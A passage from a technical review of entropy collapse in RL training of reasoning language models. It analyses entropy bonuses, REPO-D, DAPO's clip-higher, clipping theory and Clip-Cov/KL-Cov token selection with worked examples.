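where $p$ is that token's probability. The push is 0.045 times $\eta\alpha$ when $p$ is 0.99, and only 0.007 times $\eta\alpha$ when $p$ is 0.999. In absolute terms, a bonus does little at positions where the model is nearly certain.

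But the push from the reward also shrinks there, because it has the same factor $p(1-p)$. If the choice of token matters equally for the final answer, the bonus is about five times as strong relative to the reward at $p = 0.99$ as it is at $p = 0.7$. The gradient therefore partly supports Wang and colleagues' concern, even if "uniform" overstates it.

### The cost of exact entropy, and a way around it

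To compute entropy exactly, a trainer needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position in the response. For a response of 16,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that means 2.4 billion logits, or 9.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. The ordinary policy gradient needs only the log-probabilities of the 16,000 tokens the model wrote, which software such as Cut Cross-Entropy can compute without holding all the logits in memory.

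Petrenko and colleagues normally trained on Nvidia H100 processors, but when they added an exact bonus for Qwen3-32B, they had to switch to B200s, which have more memory. A trainer can also save memory by processing the logits in slices and recomputing them when needed, but this takes longer.

Their alternative, REPO-D, avoids the full calculation. It relies on the fact that the gradient of entropy has the same form as a policy gradient:

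$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{H} = -\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[L(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a)\big].$$

Adding $\beta$ times this gradient to the update is the same as leaving the objective alone and replacing each advantage with

$$A_{\text{REPO}}(a) = A(a) - \beta\,L(a).$$

This is the same corrected advantage as in the logit calculation, but it applies to a real network, where all logits share the same weights. Training can estimate the correction from the sampled token alone. Centring is optional, because subtracting the same number from every token's log-probability at a position does not change the expected gradient.

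Take the advantages from the group with two correct responses out of eight, +1.73 and −0.58, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. At the three-token position, the corrected values are:

| Sampled token | In a correct response | In a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.7 | 1.69 | −0.62 |
| Probability 0.1 | 1.88 | −0.43 |

A rare token gets a larger reward when the answer is right and a smaller penalty when it is wrong. Estimating the entropy gradient from a single sampled token is normally noisier than computing the exact sum. Petrenko and colleagues point out that some of the noise cancels here, because subtracting a small multiple of $L$ from the advantages makes them less variable when they are positively correlated with $L$, as they usually are while entropy is collapsing.

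REPO-D also varies $\beta$ by position, in proportion to the fall in entropy that the covariance formula predicts there, and adjusts the overall scale during training. The coefficient of an ordinary entropy bonus can also be adjusted automatically. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that require using apps, this kept the entropy of Qwen3-8B within about 6% of its starting value, whereas entropy fell by 64% under plain GRPO. Much of the trouble with bonuses may therefore come from keeping the coefficient constant.

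The equivalence is exact when the samples come from the current model. With several updates per batch, the two versions can differ, because an explicit bonus sits outside the clipped objective and always applies, while a correction inside the advantage disappears when the clip removes the token's gradient. The benchmark results don't show how much this matters, since Petrenko and colleagues ran the benchmarks with a variant, REPO-R, that multiplies the correction by the size of the advantage.

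Because of this equivalence, adding a bonus amounts to changing the advantages, so it can't be sharply separated from changing the update rule. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov use the same two quantities, a token's centred log-probability and its advantage, but multiply them to decide which tokens to restrain. In practice, a bonus acts on every token, including those with an advantage of zero, while Clip-Cov and KL-Cov restrain a small selection and clip-higher affects only tokens whose probability has already risen past the old clipping limit.

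### Bonuses for plausible tokens only

Some researchers have kept the bonus but narrowed it. Shen's *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) computes entropy over a smaller set of likely tokens at each position, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang et al., 2025) also restricts the bonus to likely tokens, but applies it only at the positions where entropy is highest and holds entropy near a reference level instead of pushing it up without limit.

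These changes handle a large vocabulary well. If three tokens are plausible at a position, the most entropy the bonus can reward is 1.10 nats instead of 11.9, and moving probability to other tokens doesn't increase the bonus. Applying the bonus only at selected positions also addresses the concern that it disturbs text the model should be certain about. Jiang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.6 points higher on AIME than with the best earlier entropy-based method, using the most common answer among 32 samples.

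Limiting the bonus to likely tokens leaves other problems. Finding those tokens still requires the whole distribution, so the extra memory is still needed. Besides the strength of the bonus, someone has to choose the cut-off for "likely" and, in Jiang and colleagues' method, the share of positions to include. Most importantly, a plausible token can still begin a wrong argument. The narrower bonus removes gibberish, but it does not favor uncertainty between two good methods over uncertainty between a good method and a tempting mistake.

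### Entropy inside the advantage

A method by Cheng and colleagues, from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), looks similar to REPO-D but works differently. It adds an entropy term to the advantage of each token:

$$A'_t = A_t + \min\Big(\lambda\,\mathcal{H}_t,\; \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Big).$$

$\mathcal{H}_t$ is the entropy of the full next-token distribution at position $t$. Training treats it as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* uses $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\kappa = 2$ in its comparison. At a position with an entropy of 1 nat, those settings raise a positive advantage from 1.73 to 2.13 and shrink a penalty from −0.58 to −0.29.

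The entropy-shaped advantage is meant to strengthen learning at the uncertain positions where reasoning can branch. At a given position, it adds the same amount to a common token and a rare one with the same advantage, whereas REPO-D would favour the rare one. It also makes rewards larger and penalties smaller. This shift towards rewards is unlikely to prevent collapse, because the rewards-only runs of Jin and colleagues ended in collapse. They also tried the entropy-shaped advantage itself, and it did not prevent collapse.

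## How does clip-higher preserve entropy?

Clip-higher changes the GRPO objective only by raising the upper clipping limit $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, which *DAPO* sets to 0.28 instead of the usual 0.2. The lower limit $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ stays at 0.2. The higher limit does not help raise the probability of a token that never appears in a correct response, whereas an entropy bonus would raise it if the token were rare.

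### Why the limit matters most for rare tokens

The clip limits relative change, so the absolute increase it allows depends on a token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.01 loses its gradient above 0.012 under the symmetric clip and above 0.0128 under clip-higher. For a token that starts at 0.9, the symmetric limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. The upper limit never takes effect for tokens that start above 0.83 under the symmetric clip, or above 0.78 under clip-higher.

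Rare tokens also reach the limit sooner. Raising a token's logit by 0.2 increases a probability of 0.01 to 0.0122, a 22% rise that exceeds the symmetric clip's upper limit but not clip-higher's. The same logit increase raises a probability of 0.9 to 0.917, or by only 2%. In the DAPO runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

Small gains such as this extra 0.0008 of probability compound, because the ratio starts again from 1 with every batch. If each batch raised a token's probability exactly to the limit, it would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches with the symmetric clip and 16 with clip-higher.

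DAPO keeps the lower clipping limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens in wrong responses towards zero. The model would then stop sampling those tokens.

### The clip stops a gradient, not a probability

The clip only determines whether a token contributes to the next update, so a token's probability ratio can still exceed 1.28. A token with a ratio of 1.19 keeps its full gradient under either setting, and a large step could take it to 1.4. Once the ratio is past the limit, the token's own term contributes nothing, but its probability can keep rising because AdamW carries over momentum from earlier steps and updates for other tokens change the same weights.

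The setting matters more in recipes that reuse samples heavily. DAPO splits each batch of 8,192 responses into 16 updates, and clipping can take effect in all but the first.

### DAPO's measurements

DAPO tested clip-higher on the Qwen2.5-32B base model. The model's entropy dropped quickly with the symmetric clip but stayed higher with clip-higher. In later runs, a slow rise in entropy went along with better accuracy.

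Entropy can also rise for a bad reason. When the researchers weighted every response equally in the objective, regardless of length, long responses full of gibberish and repetition received too little penalty per token. Entropy rose in this case too, but the researchers called the increase unhealthy.

To measure what each part of the recipe contributed, they added the parts one at a time and tested each version on AIME 2024, with 32 samples per problem:

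| Version | What the addition does | Mean@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| + Overlong filtering | Leaves cut-off responses out of the update | 36 |
| + Clip-higher | Raises the upper limit to 1.28 | 38 |
| + Soft overlong punishment | Penalises responses gradually as they near the length limit | 41 |
| + Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, whatever the response's length | 42 |
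| + Dynamic sampling | Replaces prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-higher added 2 of the 20 points, which is about 0.6 of a problem on the 30-problem AIME 2024. Sampling each problem 32 times reduces the noise in testing one model, but the ablation gives only one score per version, so the variation in score between training runs is unknown.

The order in which the techniques were added also matters. Low entropy can leave all the responses in a group with the same reward, and dynamic sampling, which added the most, compensates for this. If clip-higher keeps rewards varied in some of these groups, the benefits of the two techniques overlap, and the gain measured for each depends on which was added first. The ablation therefore supports a small gain from clip-higher in one recipe, but it can't establish how large the gain would be in others.

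### Base models, aligned models and the size of the limit

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) tested common training techniques separately in one software framework. The tests used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an aligned version that had already been trained further to follow instructions and reason.

Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 slowed the fall of entropy in the aligned models and improved their accuracy. It hardly changed entropy in the base models and lowered their accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that the clipping rate in the base models was only about 0.003, so loosening the limit affected few updates. They also suggest that base models are less able to find good new solutions.

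This is hard to reconcile with *DAPO*, where clip-higher helped a base model. The DAPO model was four to eight times as large, and its recipe made 16 updates per batch, which lets the probability ratios move further from 1. How often clipping occurs may therefore matter more than whether a model is aligned. Neither paper tested this by varying the number of updates.

Liu and colleagues also tried upper limits from 0.2 to 0.32 on the aligned models. The smaller model kept improving as the limit rose to 0.32, while the larger one did best at 0.28, so DAPO's value of 0.28 is not the best for every model. They describe the smaller model's pattern as an apparent "scaling law", but the evidence for it is a few settings on one model.

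They then looked at which words the clip affected. With an upper limit of 0.2, clipping often affected connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which tend to begin a new step in an argument. With 0.28, clipping became less frequent and shifted towards words such as "is" and "the". These counts support Wang and colleagues' view that a looser upper limit mainly affects uncertain positions, but they do not show that clipping connectives less often caused the gain in accuracy.

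### Two clips with opposite effects on entropy

*DAPO* explains clip-higher by the room that rare tokens have to grow. In September 2025, Park and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation that covers both limits. They start from the derivative of a token's clipped term with respect to its probability ratio $\rho$:

$$\hat{A} + \max(-\hat{A},0)\,\mathbf{1}[\rho < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}] - \max(\hat{A},0)\,\mathbf{1}[\rho > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}].$$

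A clipped update is the ordinary update plus two corrections, one for each limit. For a token with an advantage of +1.73 and a ratio above the upper limit, the upper limit's correction is −1.73, so the total is zero.

Each part has its own effect on entropy. Under the natural gradient, and leaving out a factor for how often training visits the position, the change is

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx \eta\Big(-\mathbb{E}[A L] \;-\; p_{\text{low}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|A| L \mid \text{clip-low}\big] \;+\; p_{\text{high}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A L \mid \text{clip-high}\big]\Big).$$

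Here $L$ is again the centred log-probability, which is negative for rare tokens. $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities that a token drawn from the current model is subject to clip-low and clip-high, respectively. The leading term is the covariance effect that exists without clipping. If the clipped tokens are rare, the clip-low term is positive and the clip-high term is negative.

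Clip-high lowers entropy by cancelling some rewards for rare tokens, which would have raised it. Clip-low raises entropy by cancelling some penalties on rare tokens, which would have lowered it.

At the position with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, entropy rises by 0.15 times the step size without clipping if the rarest token is right. If clip-high removes that token's reward, entropy rises by only 0.015 times the step size, a tenth as much. If the most common token is right, entropy falls by 0.31 times the step size without clipping, and by 0.21 times the step size with clip-low on the rarest token.

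Raising $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ makes clip-high less frequent, so its negative term shrinks. Removing the upper limit makes that term zero, but the covariance term remains. Clip-higher can therefore remove an additional cause of entropy collapse, but not the main one, which is the covariance term. For entropy to hold steady or rise, as it did in DAPO's later runs, something else has to offset that term, and clip-low is one candidate.

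The formula also implies that tightening the lower limit raises entropy. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of the two limits. Both limits changed entropy in the predicted directions, although the tightest lower limit, 0.1, made entropy explode.

### The assumption of one dominant token

The signs depend on the clipped tokens being rare, which is not true of every distribution. In the three-token example, the common token can rise from 0.7 to above 0.84, where the symmetric clip would remove its gradient, cancelling the token's reward and so raising entropy.

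Park and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a single token holds nearly all the probability. The clip then cannot affect that token, because its probability is too close to 1 to rise by a fifth and a small update cannot lower it by a fifth. All the other tokens count as rare. For example, if the dominant token has a probability of 0.99, entropy is at most 0.175 nats, even with the rest spread over 150,000 tokens. The boundary between rare and common is therefore at least 0.84, and no other token can have a probability above 0.01.

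With a vocabulary of that size, their proof applies only when the dominant token has a probability of at least about 0.987, and larger steps require a higher probability. On AIME 2024 problems, Park and colleagues found that the dominant token's probability reached 0.99 at 79% of positions for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 64% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

The remaining positions are the uncertain ones, where most changes in entropy occur. The proof also covers only a single update from one sampled token, and only the case where that token is the dominant one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the clipped tokens at an uncertain position may well be rare too, which DAPO's average of below 0.2 makes plausible. Still, the theorem guarantees the signs mainly where entropy can fall least, so support for the theory depends on experiments.

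Clipping has almost no effect on entropy when the distribution is nearly uniform, because every token's log-probability is then close to the average, so $L$ and both corrections are close to zero. Park and colleagues tested this on a model with the architecture of Qwen2.5-1.5B but random weights. They rewarded its responses at random and set both clipping limits to 0.02, because clipping almost never occurred at 0.2. Over 30 passes through the data, entropy varied by only about 0.00005 nats, whichever limits were active.

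The flat entropy fits the theory but is a weak test of it. Entropy is at its maximum for a uniform distribution, so small changes to the logits near that point hardly affect it. Many other theories would probably also predict flat entropy for an untrained model with meaningless rewards.

### Training on random rewards

For a trained model, random rewards are a better way to study how clipping affects entropy. If a coin toss decides each reward, advantages are unrelated to token probabilities, so the covariance term averages to zero. Any steady trend in entropy must then come from clipping or from higher-order effects that the first-order formula leaves out.

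Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way on grade-school maths problems, with three random seeds per setting. Entropy moved as predicted when they changed either limit. It fell when both limits were 0.2, so the effect of clip-high outweighed that of clip-low. Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models under symmetric clipping.

One possible reason for the imbalance is that limits of 0.8 and 1.2 are equally far from 1 in absolute terms but not in relative terms. Undoing a 20% fall takes a 25% rise, so the upper limit of 1.2 is tighter than the lower limit of 0.8. An upper limit of 1.25 would balance the lower one, and DAPO's 1.28 is slightly looser than that.

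Entropy rose under random rewards when the upper clipping limit was removed and the lower one was set to 0.2. With real rewards and the same limits, entropy fell, though less than under symmetric clipping. The real rewards therefore lowered entropy by more than clip-low raised it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Entropy fell steadily with a clip of 0.2 and rose without clipping. They turned the upper and lower limits on or off together, so their result is the net effect of both.

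Without clipping, random rewards raise entropy, although the covariance formula predicts no change. Chen and colleagues carry the calculation to second order and find that the direction of the change depends on how peaked the distribution is. With two possible tokens, random rewards lower entropy on average if the more likely token has a probability below 0.824, and raise it if the probability is higher. A language model's most likely token is above that level at most positions.

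They also found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of this model's tokens, which is lower than the rate Liu and colleagues gave as a reason why clip-higher made little difference to base models. Clipping can evidently matter even at such a low rate, at least when there is no real reward and the comparison is between clipping and not clipping.

The experiment also tested an explanation for earlier findings that random rewards improve the MATH500 scores of Qwen's mathematics models. Earlier research had attributed the improvement to the upper clip, which lets already probable answers gain more probability than improbable ones. But Chen and colleagues found that scores often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They calculate that the unclipped part of the update is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from the upper clip.

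That ratio is not conclusive, because under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero while the correction is biased in one direction. A small correction can therefore add up over many updates, as its effect on entropy shows. The training runs are stronger evidence that clipping did not cause the gains.

Chen and colleagues also found that removing the limits entirely can make training unstable. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score on MATH500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

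### One update, four ways

Since the entropy formulas leave out shared weights and AdamW, Park and colleagues tested whether the signs survive in a real network.

They tested 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, with about 397,000 response tokens in all, using Qwen2.5-3B checkpoints from three training runs. For each combination, they made one ordinary update with true rewards. They then copied the full training state, including the optimiser's running averages and the order of the data, and made the next update in four ways: without clipping, with only the lower limit, with only the upper limit, and with both. They measured entropy on the same text every time, which isolated the effect of the clip.

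| Limit switched on | Effect when the other is off | Effect when the other is on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.54 | +0.64 |
| Upper | −1.57 | −1.48 |

The values are in thousandths of a nat. With both limits applied, entropy was 0.94 thousandths of a nat lower than with no clipping. That difference is small compared with a starting entropy of a few tenths of a nat, but it can add up over the thousands of updates in a training run.

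This is the most convincing test of the theory because the four versions differed only in the clip. It confirms that, with a real optimiser, the effects have the predicted signs and clip-high's effect is dominant. But it covers only one update of one model, so it can't show how the effects accumulate once the runs start producing different samples.

### Accuracy without the upper limit

Park and colleagues also ran full training on competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared symmetric limits of 0.2 with two variants, each of which removed one limit, and trained every version with three seeds. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and AMC 2023, another competition set, with the standard deviation across seeds:

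| Setting | Pass@32 (%) | Mean@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems at least once in 32 attempts, without making a typical attempt more accurate. The largest gain in pass@32 was on AIME 2024, from 26.3% to 38.2%. The average gain was 5.0 points, about 2.3 times its standard error if the runs are independent. With three seeds, that is encouraging but not decisive.

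On MATH500, results also varied more across seeds without the upper limit, which the average doesn't show. The standard deviation rose from 2.0 to 11.0 points, while mean@32 fell from 75.6% to 71.8%. A spread that wide over three runs suggests that at least one went badly.

These runs removed the upper limit, whereas clip-higher only raises it from 1.2 to 1.28, so they support the direction of the effect but do not test DAPO's setting. The 15 combinations on the smaller model are closer to that setting, with upper limits of 1.2, 1.25 and 1.3. In those runs, too, higher entropy went with higher pass@32 on grade-school maths and had no clear relation to mean@32.

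### Does clipping bound the change in entropy?

Petrenko and colleagues explain clip-higher in another way. They present a theorem that clipping keeps the new entropy at each position within fixed limits of the old one:

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{old}} \;\le\; \mathcal{H}_{\text{new}} \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{old}}.$$

With DAPO's settings, entropy could then rise by up to 28% from one batch to the next but fall by at most 20%. They argue that because individual changes are partly random, the higher limit on increases would make entropy drift upwards.

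The proof of the upper bound takes two steps:

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{new}} \;\le\; -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a) \;\le\; -(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a).$$

The left inequality holds for any two distributions. The right one holds if no token's probability has grown by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. Swapping the two models gives the lower bound, provided no token's probability has fallen below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ times its old value.

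The algebra is correct, but the proof assumes that every token in the vocabulary stays within the limits, and clipping does not ensure this. Clipping applies only to sampled tokens, and because responses to the same prompt soon diverge, usually only one of about 150,000 tokens is sampled at each position. Even for that token, clipping stops the gradient but does not cap the probability.

A position with two possible tokens is enough for a counterexample. Suppose their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the model samples the more likely token in a correct response. If training raises that token's probability to 0.99, its ratio is 1.04, which is well within the limits, so clipping has no effect. The other token's probability falls to a fifth of its old value, but its ratio isn't in the objective because the model didn't sample it. Entropy drops from 0.199 to 0.056 nats, a 72% fall that exceeds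 the theorem's 20% bound. Even a rise to 0.965 would exceed that bound.

Entropy typically collapses when common tokens are rewarded, so the bound fails where it would be most useful. The explanation that clip-higher gives entropy more room to rise depends on this bound, so it fails too.

Petrenko and colleagues found in experiments that DAPO's clipping limits retained considerably more entropy than GRPO's, except where rounding errors in the ratios interfered. The account by Park and colleagues explains this without relying on a bound. In that account, a higher limit lets more rare tokens keep the gradient from their rewards.

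Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, that PPO's clip cannot control how the probabilities of unsampled tokens shift. Their method adds upper and lower limits on the ratio of the new policy's entropy to the old policy's. They report that adding it to DAPO consistently improved results across several benchmarks.

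## How do Clip-Cov and KL-Cov choose and restrain tokens?

Clip-higher depends only on a token's advantage and probability ratio, so it doesn't account for how the token's update affects entropy. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues introduced in May 2025, estimate that effect for every sampled token and restrain only 2 to 20 of every 10,000 tokens.

### A score for every sampled token

According to the natural-gradient formula, entropy falls at a position in proportion to the covariance between log-probabilities and advantages across the vocabulary. Training can't compute this covariance, because it would need an advantage for each of about 150,000 possible tokens and usually has one only for the token the model sampled. Cui and colleagues therefore give each sampled token $y_i$ a score:

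$$\text{score}_i = \Big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i) - \overline{\log\pi_\theta}\Big)\Big(\hat{A}_i - \overline{A}\Big),$$

where the bars are averages over all the sampled tokens in the update. The score is positive for a token that is more probable than average in a response that did better than average. It is also positive for an improbable token in a poor response. Training already has both ingredients, so the score avoids the memory cost of an exact entropy bonus.

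The average score over a batch is a covariance, but it mixes many positions. It splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}_{\text{batch}} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log\pi, A)\big] + \text{Cov}_s\big(-\mathcal{H}(s),\, \overline{A}(s)\big).$$

Here $\overline{A}(s)$ is the expected advantage of a response that reaches position $s$. The first part is the covariance in the entropy formula. The second part depends only on differences between positions, and is positive if the model tends to be more certain in responses that turn out to be correct. This seems to be the case, since Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in wrong responses than in correct ones in all 12 models they compared. Tokens in wrong responses can therefore get high scores merely because the model was uncertain there.

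### From scores to updates

Clip-Cov removes the gradient of a few high-scoring tokens:

1. Compute the score of every token in the update.
2. Find the tokens with scores between 1 and 5.
3. Choose some of them at random, up to 0.02% of all the tokens in the update.
4. Set the chosen tokens' terms in the objective to zero.

KL-Cov ranks the tokens instead and adds a penalty:

1. Compute the same scores.
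2. Take the highest-scoring 0.2% of tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, or 0.02% for Qwen2.5-32B.
3. Subtract a penalty from their terms, with a coefficient of 1, for moving away from the model that sampled them.

Cui and colleagues split each batch of 2,048 responses into eight updates of 256 responses each. If responses average 1,000 tokens, Clip-Cov removes the gradients of about 51 of the 256,000 tokens in each update. KL-Cov penalises about 512 tokens per update on the smaller model and about 51 on the larger one.

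The open-source training library verl includes both methods, and its default window, coefficient and Clip-Cov fraction match the paper's. Its default KL-Cov fraction is 0.02%, which the paper used for the 32B model. The paper used 0.2% for the 7B model, so anyone reproducing that experiment has to change the default. *Two is better than one* (2026) penalises 2% of tokens, ten times the paper's 7B fraction.

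The code also shows that Clip-Cov keeps the ordinary clip and selects only from tokens that it has not clipped. KL-Cov removes the ordinary clip, so the tokens it does not select have no limit on their ratios. A comparison between KL-Cov and GRPO therefore measures the combined effect of adding the KL penalty and removing the clip. In the single-update tests by Park and colleagues, clipping lowered entropy on balance, so some of the entropy that KL-Cov preserves may come from removing the clip. *Two is better than one* avoids this problem by keeping the clipped objective for the 98% of tokens that are not selected.

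verl averages over the tokens in a single call to the function, which may be a small slice of the batch if the trainer splits it to save memory. 0.02% of a 2,000-token slice is less than one token, but Clip-Cov can still remove one. If the slice holds a single response, GRPO gives all its tokens the same advantage, so every score is zero. Clip-Cov then selects nothing, while KL-Cov still penalises at least one token, chosen more or less arbitrarily. The same settings can therefore have different effects on different hardware.

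### Why a few tokens can shift the total

Cui and colleagues measured the scores in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All | 0.003 |

"The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models" concludes that a few outlier tokens play a dominant part in entropy collapse. The top 0.2% of tokens contribute at most about 8% of the total positive score, but they matter because the positive and negative scores almost cancel. The top half of tokens averages 0.152 and the average over all tokens is only 0.003, so the bottom half must average about −0.146. The scores of the top 0.2% add up to about twice the net total, so removing their contribution would be enough to make that total negative.

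Clip-Cov is much gentler by this measure. Judging from the table, about 2% of tokens score above 1, and Clip-Cov removes only about one in a hundred of them. The removed tokens' scores add up to roughly a tenth of the net total. Clip-Cov's upper limit of 5 also exempts many of the most extreme tokens from removal, since the top 0.02% average more than that. The lower limit of 1 is about 330 times the average score, although Cui and colleagues describe both limits as more than 500 times the average.

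*Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) tracked the same kind of covariance over 50 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and also found that a small fraction of tokens dominated it. Its method reweights the advantages of extreme tokens smoothly with a Gaussian function, so it needs no cut-off between restrained and unrestrained tokens.

### Which tokens get selected?

verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation page for the two methods, attributes falls in entropy to probable tokens with high advantages. A reader might conclude that the methods mainly restrain confident tokens in correct responses. The arithmetic of the score points elsewhere.

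Suppose the average log-probability is −0.37, which corresponds to the starting entropy that Jin and colleagues measured, and the average advantage is zero. One response in a group of eight is correct, so its advantage is 2.65 and that of the others is −0.38. A token in the correct response with a probability close to 1 has a log-probability close to 0, so its score is

$$(0 + 0.37) \times 2.65 = 0.98.$$

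This is just below Clip-Cov's lower limit. A token in a wrong response with a log-probability of −6, or a probability of about 0.0025, has a score of

$$(-6 + 0.37) \times (-0.38) \approx 2.1,$$

which is inside the window. Applying the conditions in the verl code gives the same result: the confident correct token is ineligible and the improbable wrong one is eligible. Using the other convention for the standard deviation changes the scores to 0.92 and 1.99 but not the outcome.

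No advantage in a group of eight can be higher than 2.65, so 0.98 is the highest score that any token in a correct response can have at this level of entropy. Tokens in wrong responses have no such cap. How improbable they have to be depends on how many responses were correct:

| Correct responses out of eight | Highest score in a correct response | Probabilities that put a token in a wrong response inside the window |
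|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.000001 to 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.005 to 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.47 |

On an easy problem with a single wrong response, even a fairly ordinary token in that response, with a probability of 0.05, scores about 7. That score is too high for Clip-Cov to select the token but makes it a strong candidate for KL-Cov.

These caps depend on the setting. In groups of eight, confident correct tokens could score up to 1.6 if the average log-probability were −0.6. In groups of 16, they could reach 1.4 even with an average log-probability of −0.37. But the cap falls with entropy, reaching 0.26 in groups of eight when entropy is 0.1 nats, so confident correct tokens become harder to select as training goes on. The measured scores also fit this account. The top 0.2% of tokens have an average score of 3.1. For a confident correct token in a group of eight to score that high,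 the average log-probability would have to be about −1.18, which implies an entropy more than three times the one Jin and colleagues measured.

Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by measuring how concentrated positive covariance is. In nine trained models, excluding one failed run and two models in which ties distorted the figures, the top 1% of tokens accounted for 4.6% to 12.5% of positive covariance in correct responses and 70.4% to 93.2% in wrong ones. Much of this difference existed before training, when the shares in the 3B model were 2.4% and 61.2%.

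In these figures, correct responses have many small positive scores and wrong responses have a few very large ones, as expected from the arithmetic. The cut-off for the top 1% was different for correct and wrong responses, so the figures do not show what share of the highest scores overall came from wrong responses.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov therefore seem mainly to keep improbable tokens in wrong responses from becoming even less probable. In Hao and colleagues' terms, they weaken suppression more than exploitation. Jin and colleagues, however, identified rewarded tokens as the main cause of collapse. Their control for Clip-Cov removes the gradients of randomly chosen rewarded tokens, so it probably differs from Clip-Cov in the sign of the advantage as well as in how it picks tokens.

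### A high score and a small effect

A token with a high score does not necessarily have a large effect on entropy. The score comes from the natural gradient and leaves out the factor that makes the plain gradient's effect small for rare tokens. Compare two sampled tokens, each at a position with only two possible tokens, and take the same small step $\eta$ for both:

| Sampled token | Advantage | Score | Entropy change at its position |
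|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.7, correct response | 2.65 | 0.04 | −0.28 $\eta$ |
| Probability 0.0025, wrong response | −0.38 | 2.1 | −0.01 $\eta$ |

The first token lowers entropy about 25 times as much as the second, but only the second scores high enough for Clip-Cov to select it. This may be another reason the score barely correlated with the true entropy change in the single-token tests by Hao and colleagues.

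Cui and colleagues found that restraining a tiny fraction of tokens completely changed the entropy curve. This could be because the model uses the same weights at every position. The gradient of a token's log-probability is large if the token was improbable and close to zero if it was nearly certain. Penalising a rare token can therefore change the weights a lot, which changes the probabilities at many other positions. If so, the methods work partly because high scores identify tokens with large gradients, and the covariance formula is not the full explanation.

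### What the KL-Cov penalty does

Cui and colleagues write the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the current distribution has moved from the one that produced the sample. Both their pseudo-code and verl replace it with the absolute change in the sampled token's log-probability. For a selected token, the objective is then

$$\rho\hat{A} - \beta\,|\log\rho|,$$

where $\rho$ is the probability ratio and $\beta$ is 1. The push on the token's log-probability is $\rho\hat{A} - \beta$ if the ratio is above 1 and $\rho\hat{A} + \beta$ if it is below 1.

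The penalty can easily outweigh the advantage. Suppose a selected token in a wrong response has an advantage of −0.38 and its ratio has fallen to 0.9. The push on its probability is −0.34 without the penalty and +0.66 with it, so the penalized update raises the probability back towards its old value. The probability of a token with an advantage of 2.65 and a ratio of 1.1 would still rise, because the penalty only reduces the push from 2.91 to 1.91.

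The full KL divergence would hardly affect the rare token. Its pull on a logit equals the change in the token's probability, which is only about 0.00025 if the probability falls by a tenth from 0.0025. KL-Cov instead penalizes the absolute change in log-probability, which gives a pull of 1 however small the change, and it depends on this substitution to restrain rare tokens.

The direction of the pull depends only on whether the token's probability has risen or fallen since sampling. If each of the eight updates uses a different part of the batch, as is usual, that probability has changed only because of updates on other tokens. Those updates may have raised the probability of a token in a wrong response. With a ratio of 1.1, the penalty then adds to the push from the negative advantage, taking it from −0.42 to −1.42. KL-Cov holds tokens near their sampled probabilities, but it does not always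 oppose the update that would lower entropy.

### When each method takes effect

On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1. Clip-Cov can already remove gradients because its score does not depend on the ratio, but the KL-Cov penalty is at its minimum and has no gradient. In practice, rounding can make the two computations of a log-probability differ slightly, which would be enough to give the penalty a full-strength gradient in an arbitrary direction.

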